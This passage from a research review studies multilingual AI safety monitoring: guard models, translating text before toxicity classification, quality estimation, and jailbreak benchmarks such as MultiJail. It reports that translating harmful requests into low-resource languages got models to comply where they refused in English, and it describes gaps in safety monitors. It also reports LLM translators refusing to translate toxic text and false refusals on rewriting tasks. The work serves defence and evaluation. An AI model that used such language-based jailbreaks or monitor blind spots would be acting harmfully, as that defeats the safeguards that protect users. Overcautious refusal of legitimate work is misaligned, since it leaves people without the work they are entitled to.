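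A guard model might rely more on the user's question when it reads the language of the answer poorly. If a user asks in English for a harmful answer in Swahili, the model could flag the answer correctly without understanding any of it. It might then miss a harmful Swahili answer to an innocent question. Testing with paired answers in each language would reveal this.

### Translation quality in the training data

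Kumar and colleagues asked bilingual annotators to check 50 of PolyGuard's translated items in each of the 16 non-English languages. The annotators rated translation quality at 81 out of 100 on average. The majority label for a translation nearly always matched the label for its English source, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators agreed with one another much less, at 0.46, so judging harm added more uncertainty than translation did.

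Kumar and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that use quality estimation to build a safety monitor. They had GPT-4o grade translations as entirely correct, partially correct or bad, without a reference translation, and trained a smaller model to reproduce those grades. The smaller model's grades matched GPT-4o's 82% of the time. They used the smaller model to remove poorly translated examples from PolyGuard's training data, then retrained the guard models.

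The version of PolyGuard based on Qwen2.5 got worse on most tests, while the one based on Ministral improved. Kumar and colleagues suggest that clumsy translations may have prepared the Qwen version for the messy text in toxicity tests. The quality grades covered translation errors in general, so the filter may have removed many examples that were awkward but still clearly harmful or harmless. A filter that removed only translations that changed the meaning might work better.

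### Extending a guard model to 100 languages

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover low-resource languages without any training data in them. They started with XLM-R, an encoder already trained on text in 100 languages, and chose which languages to use for safety training as follows:

1. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R.
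2. They averaged the resulting vectors for each language, which gave every language a position in the model's internal space.
3. A clustering algorithm sorted the languages into eight groups with similar positions.
4. They picked one or two languages with plenty of data from each group, 13 in total, including Hindi, Arabic and Swahili.
5. They translated an English safety dataset into the other 12 and trained XLM-R to label text safe or unsafe.

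The larger version of CREST has about half a billion parameters. Its average F1 over six tests was 86.3 in English. In 11 low-resource languages that its safety training did not include, the average ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Slovenian and Javanese, with 83.7 in Pashto, 83.9 in Hausa and 85.6 in Marathi. The gap was larger on some individual tests, such as JBB-Behaviors, where CREST scored 78.1 in English and 68.6 in Thai.

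Other experiments suggest that training on a related language can work about as well as training on the target language. On Assamese, a model trained only on Hindi scored 83.9, while one trained on Assamese scored 84.7. On Sindhi, the Hindi model scored 86.1, while one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. Training on Hindi beat training on Chinese by 3.6 points on Indic languages, but training on Chinese beat training on Hindi by less than a point on East and Southeast Asian languages.

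However, all the non-English training data and the six main tests are machine-translated. If the translation systems replaced slang with standard vocabulary, the slang would be missing from both CREST's training data and those tests. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that translation quality limits what their scores can show, especially in low-resource languages.

### Slang, mixed languages and local meaning

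Direct reading has the clearest advantage when the harm depends on the exact wording. In the joint testing exercise, an English prompt asked a model to forge someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used the more neutral *menyalin* ("copy"). A monitor that translates Malay into English could lose the same kind of distinction.

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built LionGuard 2, a guard model for Singapore, where people often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in a single sentence. This mixture, called Singlish, also has its own slang and abbreviations. LionGuard 2 uses an OpenAI model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small classifier then labels the embedding. The classifier needs only 26,207 training texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums, and takes less than two minutes to retrain. The Singapore government already uses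 LionGuard 2.

The F1 scores on RabakBench, a Singaporean safety test, show how much the best choice depends on the language:

| System | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.6 | 73.0 |

LionGuard 2 scored 87.8 and 78.4 on the Chinese and Malay versions, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. Local data accounted for most of the difference. A classifier trained only on Singaporean comments averaged 80.3, while one trained only on public English datasets averaged 45.3. Random misspellings and punctuation lowered LionGuard 2's Singlish score by only 1.5 points, compared with almost 12 for OpenAI Moderation.

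To improve the weak Tamil results, Tan and colleagues translated their Singlish data into Malay and Tamil with GPT-4o mini. Adding the translations to the Singlish training data cut the Tamil score from 50.9 to 23.1. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that GPT-4o mini had toned down toxic language or misunderstood the context. If a translated insult becomes harmless but keeps its "unsafe" label, the classifier learns to flag harmless text. A monitor that translated Singlish comments before checking them could miss toxic ones for the same reason.

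Text that mixes languages is also difficult for guard models that read it directly. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94.1 to 88.6 when versions that switched between languages replaced a set of English attack prompts. That is still a high score, and with direct reading nobody has to decide which language a translation system should expect.

### Results on text that nobody translated

Tests built from translated English prompts may overstate how well guard models handle text originally written in other languages. PolyGuard caught 85% of the toxic texts in an English collection and 84% in a Portuguese one, but only 46% in a collection of Thai tweets, even though Thai is one of its training languages. The collections differ in content and labelling, so language may explain only part of the gap.

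*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test in 13 language settings that was created without translation. Language models extracted safety rules from local AI regulations and wrote the test material directly in each language, taking account of local institutions and customs. Three guard models had lower F1 scores on the model responses in this test than on those in PolyGuardPrompts. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 0.71 to 0.06, PolyGuard from 0.57 to 0.33, and a guard model trained on CultureGuard, a dataset adapted to local cultures, from 0.60 to 0.17.

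The lack of translation is not the only possible cause of these drops. Zhao and colleagues chose borderline responses, and many of the rules are specific to one country's regulations. The guard models that did best, BabelGuard-7B with 0.66 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B with 0.61, were given the relevant rule. The results are averages that include English, so the other models may have scored low in every language because they lacked the rules. On simpler prompts, the scores were much closer to those on translated tests, with 0.71 for PolyGuard and 0.61 for Qwen3Guard-8B.

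In a small direct comparison of reading originals and reading translations, Bansal and Mishra tested CREST on IndicSafe, a collection of texts in Indian languages with local safety labels, and on an English translation of it. The larger CREST model scored 81.8 on the originals and 84.9 on the translation. The larger PolyGuard model, which does not support most of these languages, scored 91.4 on the translation. Here, the stronger English classifier more than made up for any local meaning lost in translation. Bell and colleagues make the same comparison across many more languages in their study of toxic comments, which the next section covers.

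## Detecting toxic text in 17 languages by translating it into English

*Translate, then Detect* uses public comments in 17 languages to test whether software finds toxic comments more reliably in the original or in an English translation. Bell and colleagues also examined several factors that might determine how much translation helps, including a QE score.

### The comments and the systems

The comments come from ten datasets, drawn from sources including social media and Wikimedia discussion pages. Bell and colleagues used only text that people had written and labelled. The test sets range from 500 comments in Hebrew to 21,000 in Portuguese. The labels mark hate speech against a group in some sets and any abusive or offensive language in others.

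Five systems translated the comments into English. One was NLLB, a dedicated translation model that covers 200 languages. Three were general LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B), and the last was a version of Llama with extra training in translation. Eight freely available toxicity classifiers, all small encoder models, then assessed the comments. Four support English.

Some direct classifiers had an advantage because their training data came from the same source as the test comments. Bell and colleagues therefore reported these "matching" classifiers separately from off-the-shelf ones trained on other data. Most languages have no matching classifier, so an organisation will usually have to choose between an off-the-shelf classifier and translation.

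Every system gives each comment a toxicity score and is evaluated by AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. In Ukrainian, the best combination of translator and English classifier had an AUC of 0.85, so it ranked the toxic comment higher in 85% of such pairs. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it can be calculated without choosing the threshold that a live monitor needs. Two systems with the same AUC can have different miss rates at the same false alarm rate.

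### Translation usually won

These are the best AUCs for ten of the languages:

| Language | Off-the-shelf classifier, original text | Matching classifier, original text | English classifier, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
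| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Translation beat the best off-the-shelf classifier in 13 of 16 languages (Amharic had no off-the-shelf result). However, in four of those 13, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, both systems scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, so neither is usable for monitoring. The Hindi comments come from the same dataset as these four and also scored below 0.5, so the problem may be the dataset or its labels rather than the languages. In the ten languages where at least one method did better than chance, translation scored higher in all but Arabic.

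The comparison also gave translation more chances to win. Five translators and four English-reading classifiers make 20 combinations, and Bell and colleagues picked the one that did best on each language's test comments. Some languages, such as Thai and Hebrew, had only one direct classifier. A fairer test used the same multilingual classifier on the original and the translation. Translation still won in 12 of 16 languages, although they again picked the best of several translators.

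Translation outperformed matching classifiers in three of seven languages: Amharic, German and Turkish. The two methods tied to two decimal places in French and Italian, while translation scored 0.01 lower in Spanish and clearly lower only in Russian. For an organisation considering paying people to label thousands of comments in a new language, translation might work almost as well without the labels. The Amharic result needs checking before anyone relies on it. Amharic has the least web text of the 17 languages and the translator was the 8-billion-parameter Llama, yet the AUC for Amharic is the highest in the study.

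### What the quality scores predict

To see where translation helps most, Bell and colleagues used one English classifier for all translations and one multilingual classifier for all originals. They defined the benefit of translation as the difference:

benefit = AUC on the translation − AUC on the original

The benefit of translating is the English classifier's score minus the multilingual classifier's score, so scores of 0.80 and 0.70 would give a benefit of 0.10. The benefit tended to be larger for languages with more web text. It also rose with the average quality of translations from each language, as estimated by CometKiwi-DA-XL, the larger 2023 version of CometKiwi. The benefit rose with quality for both translators plotted, Llama and NLLB, but depended on it more strongly with NLLB.

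This is some of the most direct evidence that QE scores can help in designing a monitor. But CometKiwi scored translations of sentences from *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025), a general translation benchmark, not translations of the comments. A translator that handles benchmark sentences well might still fail on slang, deliberate misspellings or comments that mix languages, or refuse to translate an insult.

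The plot covers only seven languages: Arabic, German, Hindi, Portuguese, Russian, Thai and Ukrainian. Bell and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. With seven points, one or two unusual languages could create a trend or hide one. Most of the languages also have their own dataset and labelling rules, so they differ in more than translation quality.

The trend with web text covers 12 languages but has a similar weakness. The six languages with the least web text (Kannada, Telugu, Malayalam, Tamil, Hebrew and Hindi) are also the six in which every system scored below 0.5. Translation may have shown little benefit there because none of the classifiers worked on those comments, however good the translation was.

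QE scores are less reliable for some languages. Alastruey and colleagues compared CometKiwi's scores with human ratings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.541 for translation between two high-resource languages but 0.353 from a low-resource language into a high-resource one. Translating Igbo or Lao into English is probably closer to the second case.

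### Choosing a route and trusting a translation

Suppose a translator loses the insult in 3% of toxic German comments and 10% of toxic Thai ones, and German has the higher average QE score. The averages correctly indicate that translation is safer for German. But QE scores can help a monitor find the 3% only if those translations score lower than the other German ones.

Alastruey and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they would. In a manual comparison, they found that automatic metrics often scored a sentence too high when only its key word was wrong. For example, one translation turned a Swedish sentence about a growing cucumber into one about a tomato, and the metrics penalised it less than the study's guidelines for human raters would. In a toxic comment, the key word is often the insult. If the translator replaces it with something mild, the rest of the sentence can still be mostly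 correct.

They call this kind of loss deleted toxicity, as opposed to added toxicity, where the translation is more toxic than the source. Their tests focus on added toxicity because people who use translations tend to find it more objectionable, but deleted toxicity is the greater risk for safety monitoring.

Scoring every translated comment in Bell and colleagues' data could show whether the English classifier makes more mistakes when the translation scores low. If it does, a monitoring system could send comments with scores below a threshold to another reader.

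Until then, their result is safest to use as a first filter. An organisation could estimate translation quality for each language from general text, try translation where the estimate is high, and check that choice against labelled examples of the text it wants to monitor. Bell and colleagues treat their results as general trends and warn against drawing conclusions about any single language.

### Why low-resource languages seem to give opposite answers

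Although translation helped least in languages with little web text, Bell and colleagues also recommend running a conventional English classifier on translations, rather than using an LLM judge, for low-resource languages. In six of the seven low-resource languages, an LLM judge did better on translations than on the original text. The conventional classifier did better on translations than the LLM judge did, also in six of the seven.

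The results differ because each comparison measured translation against a different system. The comparison by web text used a small multilingual classifier, and the comparison with judges used Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to answer "toxic" or "not toxic". Suppose that in Kannada the classifier scores 60, translation 60 and the Llama judge 50, and that in German they score 70, 85 and 84 (invented figures). Translation's lead over the classifier then grows from 0 points in Kannada to 15 in German, while its lead over the judge shrinks from 10 points to 1.

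The measure also changed, because the judge gives a label instead of a score. Bell and colleagues compared accuracy, the share of comments labelled correctly. If most of the texts are harmless, a system can have high accuracy and still miss most of the harm, as with the judge in the joint testing exercise. This matters because the seven languages with the least web text are Amharic and the six where AUC was below 0.5. If those are the seven in question, some of translation's wins may have little to do with recognising toxic text.

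Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and the stronger judges and guard models described in the previous section might match or outperform translation. Conventional direct classifiers have improved too. OmniTOX, which Alastruey and colleagues released in 2026, classifies text in 1,600 languages without translating it. Across 30 languages, its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.97 and averaged 0.86, compared with 0.80 for its predecessor. Those tests used different comments from Bell and colleagues' data, so the figures do not show whether OmniTOX would beat translation on that data.

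### When the translator refuses

When an LLM refuses to translate a toxic comment, the English classifier receives a polite apology, which it will probably score as harmless. Even a low refusal rate can hide many toxic comments, because the refusals fall mainly on toxic text. If 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic and the translator refuses 5% of the total, all of them toxic, half of the toxic comments never reach the classifier.

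Bell and colleagues used a separate model, Minos, to find refusals in Llama's translations. They show the refusal rates only in bar charts. Thai had the highest rate, on a chart whose scale goes up to 20%. The scale goes up to 5% for Hindi, Spanish, French, Portuguese, German, Italian, Turkish and Russian, and up to 0.3% for the other eight languages, including Arabic, Tamil and Amharic. A low rate could be a sign of poor translation. Llama may seldom refuse Amharic insults because it does not recognise them, in which case it may also mistranslate them.

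Human annotators checked a small sample of the suspected refusals in five languages. All the Thai and German ones were real, compared with 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Arabic. The already low rates in Arabic and Malayalam are therefore probably overestimates.

Fine-tuning Llama on translation examples reduced refusals in every language, and the annotators judged the fine-tuned model's translation valid in every case they checked. AUC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of data. It fell in some low-resource languages, so fine-tuning should be tested in each language even if it removes the refusals.

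Refusals also vary with the type of text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine LLMs declined to rewrite toxic English text in a harmless form, a task similar to translating it. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the time on one dataset, the lowest rate of the nine, but 32.5% on another that contained many more names of social groups. A refusal rate measured on one kind of comment may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

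Refusals may be one of the easier problems for a translation check to solve. An apology has almost nothing in common with the source text, so a QE model should score it very low, and the monitor could then send the original to another translator. A simpler system could flag any text the translator refuses to translate, because the refusal itself suggests that the text may be harmful. Bell and colleagues did not test either option.

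### From public comments to model answers

Toxicity classifiers look for abusive language, which toxic comments usually contain, but a model can give harmful help without using any. For example, polite instructions for opening a bank account in a neighbour's name contain no insult, so a toxicity classifier might pass them in every language. *SingGuard* draws a related distinction between prompts and responses, noting that to judge a response, a guard model has to recognise harmful assistance and technical jargon as well as harmful intent.

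AI answers pose different translation problems from social media posts. They tend to use standard spelling and little slang, which should make them easier to translate, but they are longer, and the harm may depend on a quantity or on one step in a list. Some are barely usable even before translation. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, examined non-harmful answers that four small models gave when told to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% cited language difficulties or failed to do the task. A QE model might give the translation of a garbled answer a low score even if the translation is accurate.

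The same study contains the closest repeat of Bell and colleagues' comparison on model answers. Nawal and colleagues gave AI models harmful requests along with a web page that could help with them. GPT-4o then rated the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. For four low-resource languages, they also translated a sample of the answers into English with NLLB and had GPT-4o rate them again. The table combines their two experiments for Igbo and Swahili:

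| Language | Answers | Same verdict | Safe in original, harmful in English | Harmful in original, safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 332 | 79% | 51 | 18 |
| Swahili | 319 | 87% | 26 | 16 |
| Lao | 75 | 83% | 10 | 3 |
| Haitian Creole | 76 | 95% | 3 | 1 |

Across the four languages, translation changed 90 of 410 safe verdicts to harmful (22%) and 38 of 392 harmful verdicts to safe (10%). These answers have no human labels, so we don't know which verdicts were right. GPT-4o may have detected harm in English that it missed in Igbo, which would be a reason to translate. NLLB's translations may also have made some answers look more harmful than they were. Many of the changes were borderline; when only a score of 4 or 5 counted as harmful, about 90% or more of the verdicts agreed in every sample. All the answers responded to harmful requests, so verdicts on ordinary conversations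 would probably change less often.

The choice of translator also affected the verdicts. Nawal and colleagues repeated the test on 312 Igbo and Swahili answers with Microsoft's translator. GPT-4o's verdicts on the two English versions of the same answer agreed between 72.6% and 90.4% of the time, depending on the sample. A monitor could use such disagreements as a warning, but it would have to translate and judge everything twice. Scoring these translations with a QE model would show whether the model can provide the same warning with less computation.

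### How much guard models could gain

Guard models often do better on English conversations, which suggests that translation could help them too. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues measured this gap in *UbuntuGuard* (2026). They used LLMs to write conversations based on questions from experts in six African countries, then translated them into ten African languages with Google Translate. A guard model had to decide whether the AI's replies broke a written policy. These are the F1 scores when the policy stayed in English and only the language of the conversation changed:

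| Guard model | English conversations | African-language conversations |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.7 | 30.3 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 58.3 | 60.5 |

For the best of these models, the gap is more than 12 points. Translating the text back into English would close the whole gap only if the translation were perfect, and Abdullahi and colleagues did not try translating. PolyGuard has no gap, so translating for it would only add cost and errors.

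Abdullahi and colleagues also used QE on individual texts, which Bell and colleagues did not. They scored each translation with GEMBA-MQM and had native speakers of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo check 20 examples per language. Translations scoring above 70% seemed to preserve the policies' meaning reliably, so the researchers discarded any example whose policy or conversation scored lower. This left 2,307 of 3,572 test examples, and only 98 of 388 in Igbo. They based the 70% threshold on 80 checks and applied it to six other languages without having native speakers check it there. They also set it for translations out of English, not into it.

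For guard models that supervise AI agents, the case for translation depends on the model. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, translated the user's request into up to five languages and left the record of the agent's actions unchanged. Nemotron Nano 9B's attack detection rate was 7.4 percentage points lower when the request was in Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five languages, but it also gave the same verdicts when they removed the request, so its consistency does not show that it understands Amharic. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in German, French or Turkish, the three languages they tested it in. Translation could therefore help the smaller guards most, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger leave that experiment to future work.

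## Jailbreak tests in ten languages and the translation errors inside them

Researchers usually test whether a model refuses harmful requests in other languages by translating English requests and counting how often the model complies. A prompt that gets the model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse is called a jailbreak. If the model complies in Bengali but not in English, its safety training may be weaker in Bengali, or the translation may have changed the request. Quality estimation could help distinguish these explanations. Most of the evidence concerns translation out of English, but a monitor needs translation into English.

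### The finding from 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages. They gave the translations to GPT-4, translated its answers back into English and labelled each answer as compliance, refusal or unclear. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic.

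The study's best-known figure is a 79% success rate for four low-resource languages combined. A request counted as successful if GPT-4 complied in at least one of the four, since an attacker could try them all. By the same measure, the rate was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of data and 11% for four with plenty.

Many answers fell into neither main category. In Hmong and Guarani, about two-thirds were unclear, often because GPT-4 produced nonsense or merely translated the request. It also misread some requests, for example taking "script" in a request for a hacking script to mean the text of a play. Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether the unclear answers came from mistranslated prompts or from GPT-4's weak command of the language. Errors in translating the answers back into English could also have affected the labels.

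In the same year, Yue Deng and colleagues released MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They too found that models were less safe in low-resource languages. The models tested in both studies are long out of date, but researchers still use MultiJail. The most detailed study of how translation errors affect a safety test is based on it.

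### Ten tries at every prompt

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most were smaller, cheaper models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each model at up to four levels of output randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. They ran all 3,150 MultiJail prompts ten times on each configuration, which produced about 1.9 million responses.

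Repeating the prompts matters because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, which happened more often in low-resource languages. A test that tries each prompt only once could record a Swahili refusal that the model would not repeat.

GPT-5.2 graded the responses in their original languages from 1 (a full violation) to 5 (a clear refusal), and a 4 or 5 counted as safe. Two of the authors checked 300 of its verdicts and agreed with 93% and 97% of them. Native speakers helped only with Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The check relied on Google Translate for the other languages, so it could have missed the same subtleties that a monitor loses in translation. Three LLM judges scored a larger sample and disagreed about whether a response was safe 16.0% of the time in Javanese and 9.5% in English.

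### What the formula separates

A raw failure rate mixes several causes: a weak model, a difficult prompt, a difficult language and a bad translation. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from a table of right and wrong answers. Here the students are model configurations, the questions are prompts and the right answer is a safe response:

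P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. An x of 0 gives 0.5, and larger values give probabilities closer to 1. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Varies by |
|---|---|---|
| θ | general ability to respond safely | model |
| δ | how much safer or less safe the model is in this language than in English | model and language |
| β | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | prompt |
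| γ | how much harder the language makes prompts in general | language |
| τ | extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | prompt and language |
| α | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | prompt |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition. Translation errors should appear mainly in τ, the cross-lingual gap. Because γ accounts for the overall difficulty of Bengali, a Bengali prompt gets a large τ when it causes far more trouble than its English version and the other Bengali prompts would predict.

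Suppose a model has an ability of 0.9, close to the average in the study, and no language-specific deficit, so δ = 0. The prompt has a hardness of −2 and a discrimination of 1, and the language adds a difficulty of 0.2. These last three values are invented, but the gaps (τ) are real averages, 0.125 for prompts that native speakers rated as good or excellent translations and 0.582 for those rated poor or unintelligible.

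- good translation: 0.9 − (−2 + 0.2 + 0.125) = 2.575, so P(safe) is about 0.93
- bad translation: 0.9 − (−2 + 0.2 + 0.582) = 2.118, so P(safe) is about 0.89

In 1,000 tries, the model would give about 71 unsafe responses to the well-translated prompt and 107 to the badly translated one. How much a bad translation raises the failure rate depends heavily on the other terms. With a discrimination of 2.72, the average in the study, the probabilities of a safe response would be 0.999 and 0.997, or about one and three unsafe responses in 1,000.

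Separating γ from τ takes an extra assumption, because raising Bengali's γ by 1 and lowering every Bengali τ by 1 would leave the formula's predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 prompts that seemed most consistent across languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also used a prior that pulls the other τ values towards zero unless the data give strong evidence against this. In simulations meant to resemble the real data, 2.5% to 27% of the prompts chosen this way were not truly consistent.

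The gaps do contain useful information. Including τ in the formula raised the AUC of its predictions for a random held-out fifth of the data from 0.887 to 0.939. But the list of the most extreme prompts depends on using English as the reference language. With another reference language, only about 55 of the top 100 prompts stayed the same on average.

### Models that failed most in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe responses most often in English, the result that differs most from the 2023 studies. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe responses on 22.0% of English attempts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. GPT models more often followed the older pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

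An LLM check attributed only about 2% of Grok's responses to incomprehension, and excluding them changed its failure rates by less than a percentage point, so misunderstood requests probably don't explain why Grok looked safer in Bengali. Prompts written by English speakers may also work best in English. Zhang and colleagues point out that 22 of 53 configurations also failed most in English on XSafety, a different test, but this doesn't settle the matter because XSafety's prompts were also English originals. The difference between model families is better evidence against this explanation, since every family received the same prompts.

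Counting configurations overstates how common the pattern is, because several are the same model at different settings. But the pattern also held for six of the 16 models at their standard setting. An organisation therefore can't assume that English needs the least monitoring, and should measure failure rates for each model it uses.

Tests on other datasets also found patterns that vary by model. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, gave open-weight models harmful prompts in nine languages and had their own guard model classify the responses. These are the percentages of safe responses for some of the models:

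| Model | English | Hindi | Average of eight other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 4B, reasoning off | 97.1 | 35.9 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 94.5 | 69.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 95.9 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.7 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90.8 | 93.2 | 93.1 |

Almost two-thirds of the Nemotron model's responses in Hindi were unsafe, a worse result than the eight-language average, which includes Hindi. Turning on reasoning reduced Qwen's gap. Gemma 3 was slightly less safe in English. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the guard model that graded them may be more accurate in some languages than in others.

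Safety can also differ between languages on only one kind of request. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduced M-ALERT, which has about 15,000 prompts in each of five European languages. On requests for propaganda, 55% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses were safe in English, compared with 93% to 98% in French, German, Italian and Spanish.

Friedrich and colleagues checked some of these prompts by hand and concluded that translation was not the cause. In one of their examples, however, a small difference in wording might have affected the result. The English prompt asks for "a fake news article" about Donald Trump, and Llama wrote one. The German prompt asks for *einen gefälschten Artikel*, "a faked article", and Llama refused. The German leaves out "news", and *gefälscht* can also suggest forgery. Most readers would accept the translation, and a QE model would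 probably score it as acceptable too.

### Translation quality explained about 1% of the gap

Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of MultiJail's translations in several ways, which provide different kinds of evidence about QE:

- CometKiwi compares the translation with the source alone, so it is a true QE model.
- COMET, a related model, also needs a reference translation. The researchers do not say what they used as the reference.
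- xCOMET can work with or without a reference.
- LaBSE turns each text into a vector and measures how similar the two vectors are. It needs no reference, but it was not built to predict translation quality.
- One native speaker each for Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 315 translations in that language from 1 to 5.

Better translations had slightly smaller gaps. The correlation between the automatic scores and τ was about −0.10, so translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ. With the native speakers' ratings, the correlation was only −0.010. On XSafety, which used Google Translate, it was about −0.02.

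The correlation can be this weak despite the difference between 0.582 and 0.125 in the worked example because bad translations were rare. The native speakers gave a 1 or 2 to only 40 of the 945 translations, and a 4 or 5 to 839. Errors can have a large effect on a few prompts but explain little of the variation across all of them. These are also rank correlations, which use only the order of the gaps, so the prompt with the largest gap has the same influence no matter how far it is above the next one.

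The 1% figure therefore applies to a dataset in which most translations were good. It is some evidence that translation errors did not create the overall differences between languages on MultiJail. Translation errors might explain much more in a dataset where a quarter of the translations were bad.

### The six severe mistranslations

Among the 50 translations with the most extreme gaps, six had a rating of 1 or 2 from the native speaker. If bad translations were spread evenly, there would be about two (50 × 40/945). The six come from four English prompts:

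| Language | English prompt asks about | Translation asks about | Gap (τ) | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | hot-wiring a car | heating or warming a car | 8.2 | 43% |
| Bengali | selling drugs to children | selling them medicine | 5.2 | 70% |
| Chinese | hot-wiring a car | starting a car with wires, with less sense of crime | 2.4 | 88% |
| Chinese | drugging someone's drink | secretly drinking it | 1.8 | 91% |
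| Bengali | drugging someone's drink | drinking it | 1.7 | 94% |
| Bengali | attacking a country with nuclear weapons | letting a country build them | 1.3 | 69% |

Most of these errors make the request milder, and several come from slang. The English prompt about the drink uses the verb "roofie", which both translators seem to have misunderstood. More than 90% of the responses to those two translations counted as safe, but a safe response to a question about taking someone's drink does not show that a model would refuse to help drug it.

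It is less certain that the errors caused the gaps. The hot-wire prompt also had a gap above 5 in Swahili, Thai, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian. In Thai it was 7.9, almost as large as in Bengali, but the Thai version was not among the severe mistranslations. Perhaps several translators chose phrases that were slightly too mild. The English word "hot-wire" might also suggest theft so clearly that models refuse it more readily than an accurate description in another language.

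The hot-wire prompt also affects a broader finding. Zhang and colleagues report that extreme gaps were largest for physical crimes, with theft first. In their top 100, theft has an average gap of 4.0 over 18 combinations of prompt and language. At least eight of those use the hot-wire prompt. Without those eight, theft's average would drop to about 2.1, near the bottom of the list.

Many extreme gaps were not caused by poor translation. The native speakers reviewed 30 extreme cases in which they had rated the translation a perfect 5, and found a cultural or conceptual difference in 12. One Bengali prompt was a request for an American politician's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. In five of the 12, an accurate translation still seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone. A QE model should give all 30 translations a high score, so it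 would not detect these problems.

Some of the prompts were unsuitable even in English. GPT-5.2 classified 45 of the 315 originals as harmless or mostly harmless, including a request for ways to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Answering that request is not a safety failure, and checking the translations would not reveal the error.

### Whether CometKiwi would have found them

There is no direct evidence that CometKiwi would have caught the six mistranslations. The study's appendix gives the native speaker's rating, the gap and the percentage of safe responses for each, but not the automatic scores.

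It does show how well each metric agreed with the native speakers overall. The figures are rank correlations over 315 prompts per language, where 1 would mean that both put the translations in the same order:

| Metric | Bengali | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| COMET | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| xCOMET | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| LaBSE | 0.18 | 0.15 | −0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics may be less unreliable for low-resource languages than people expect, since agreement with human ratings was highest in Bengali. But even that agreement was weak. In Chinese, which has far more data, CometKiwi ranked the translations very differently from the native speaker. This may partly be because most translations were good, so the ratings had many ties and little variation to predict. Some of the disagreement may also come from the rater, since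 each language had only one.

CometKiwi may well miss some of the six. In the translation about the drink, a single verb is wrong and most of the sentence is correct and fluent. Alastruey and colleagues found that metrics often score this kind of translation too high.

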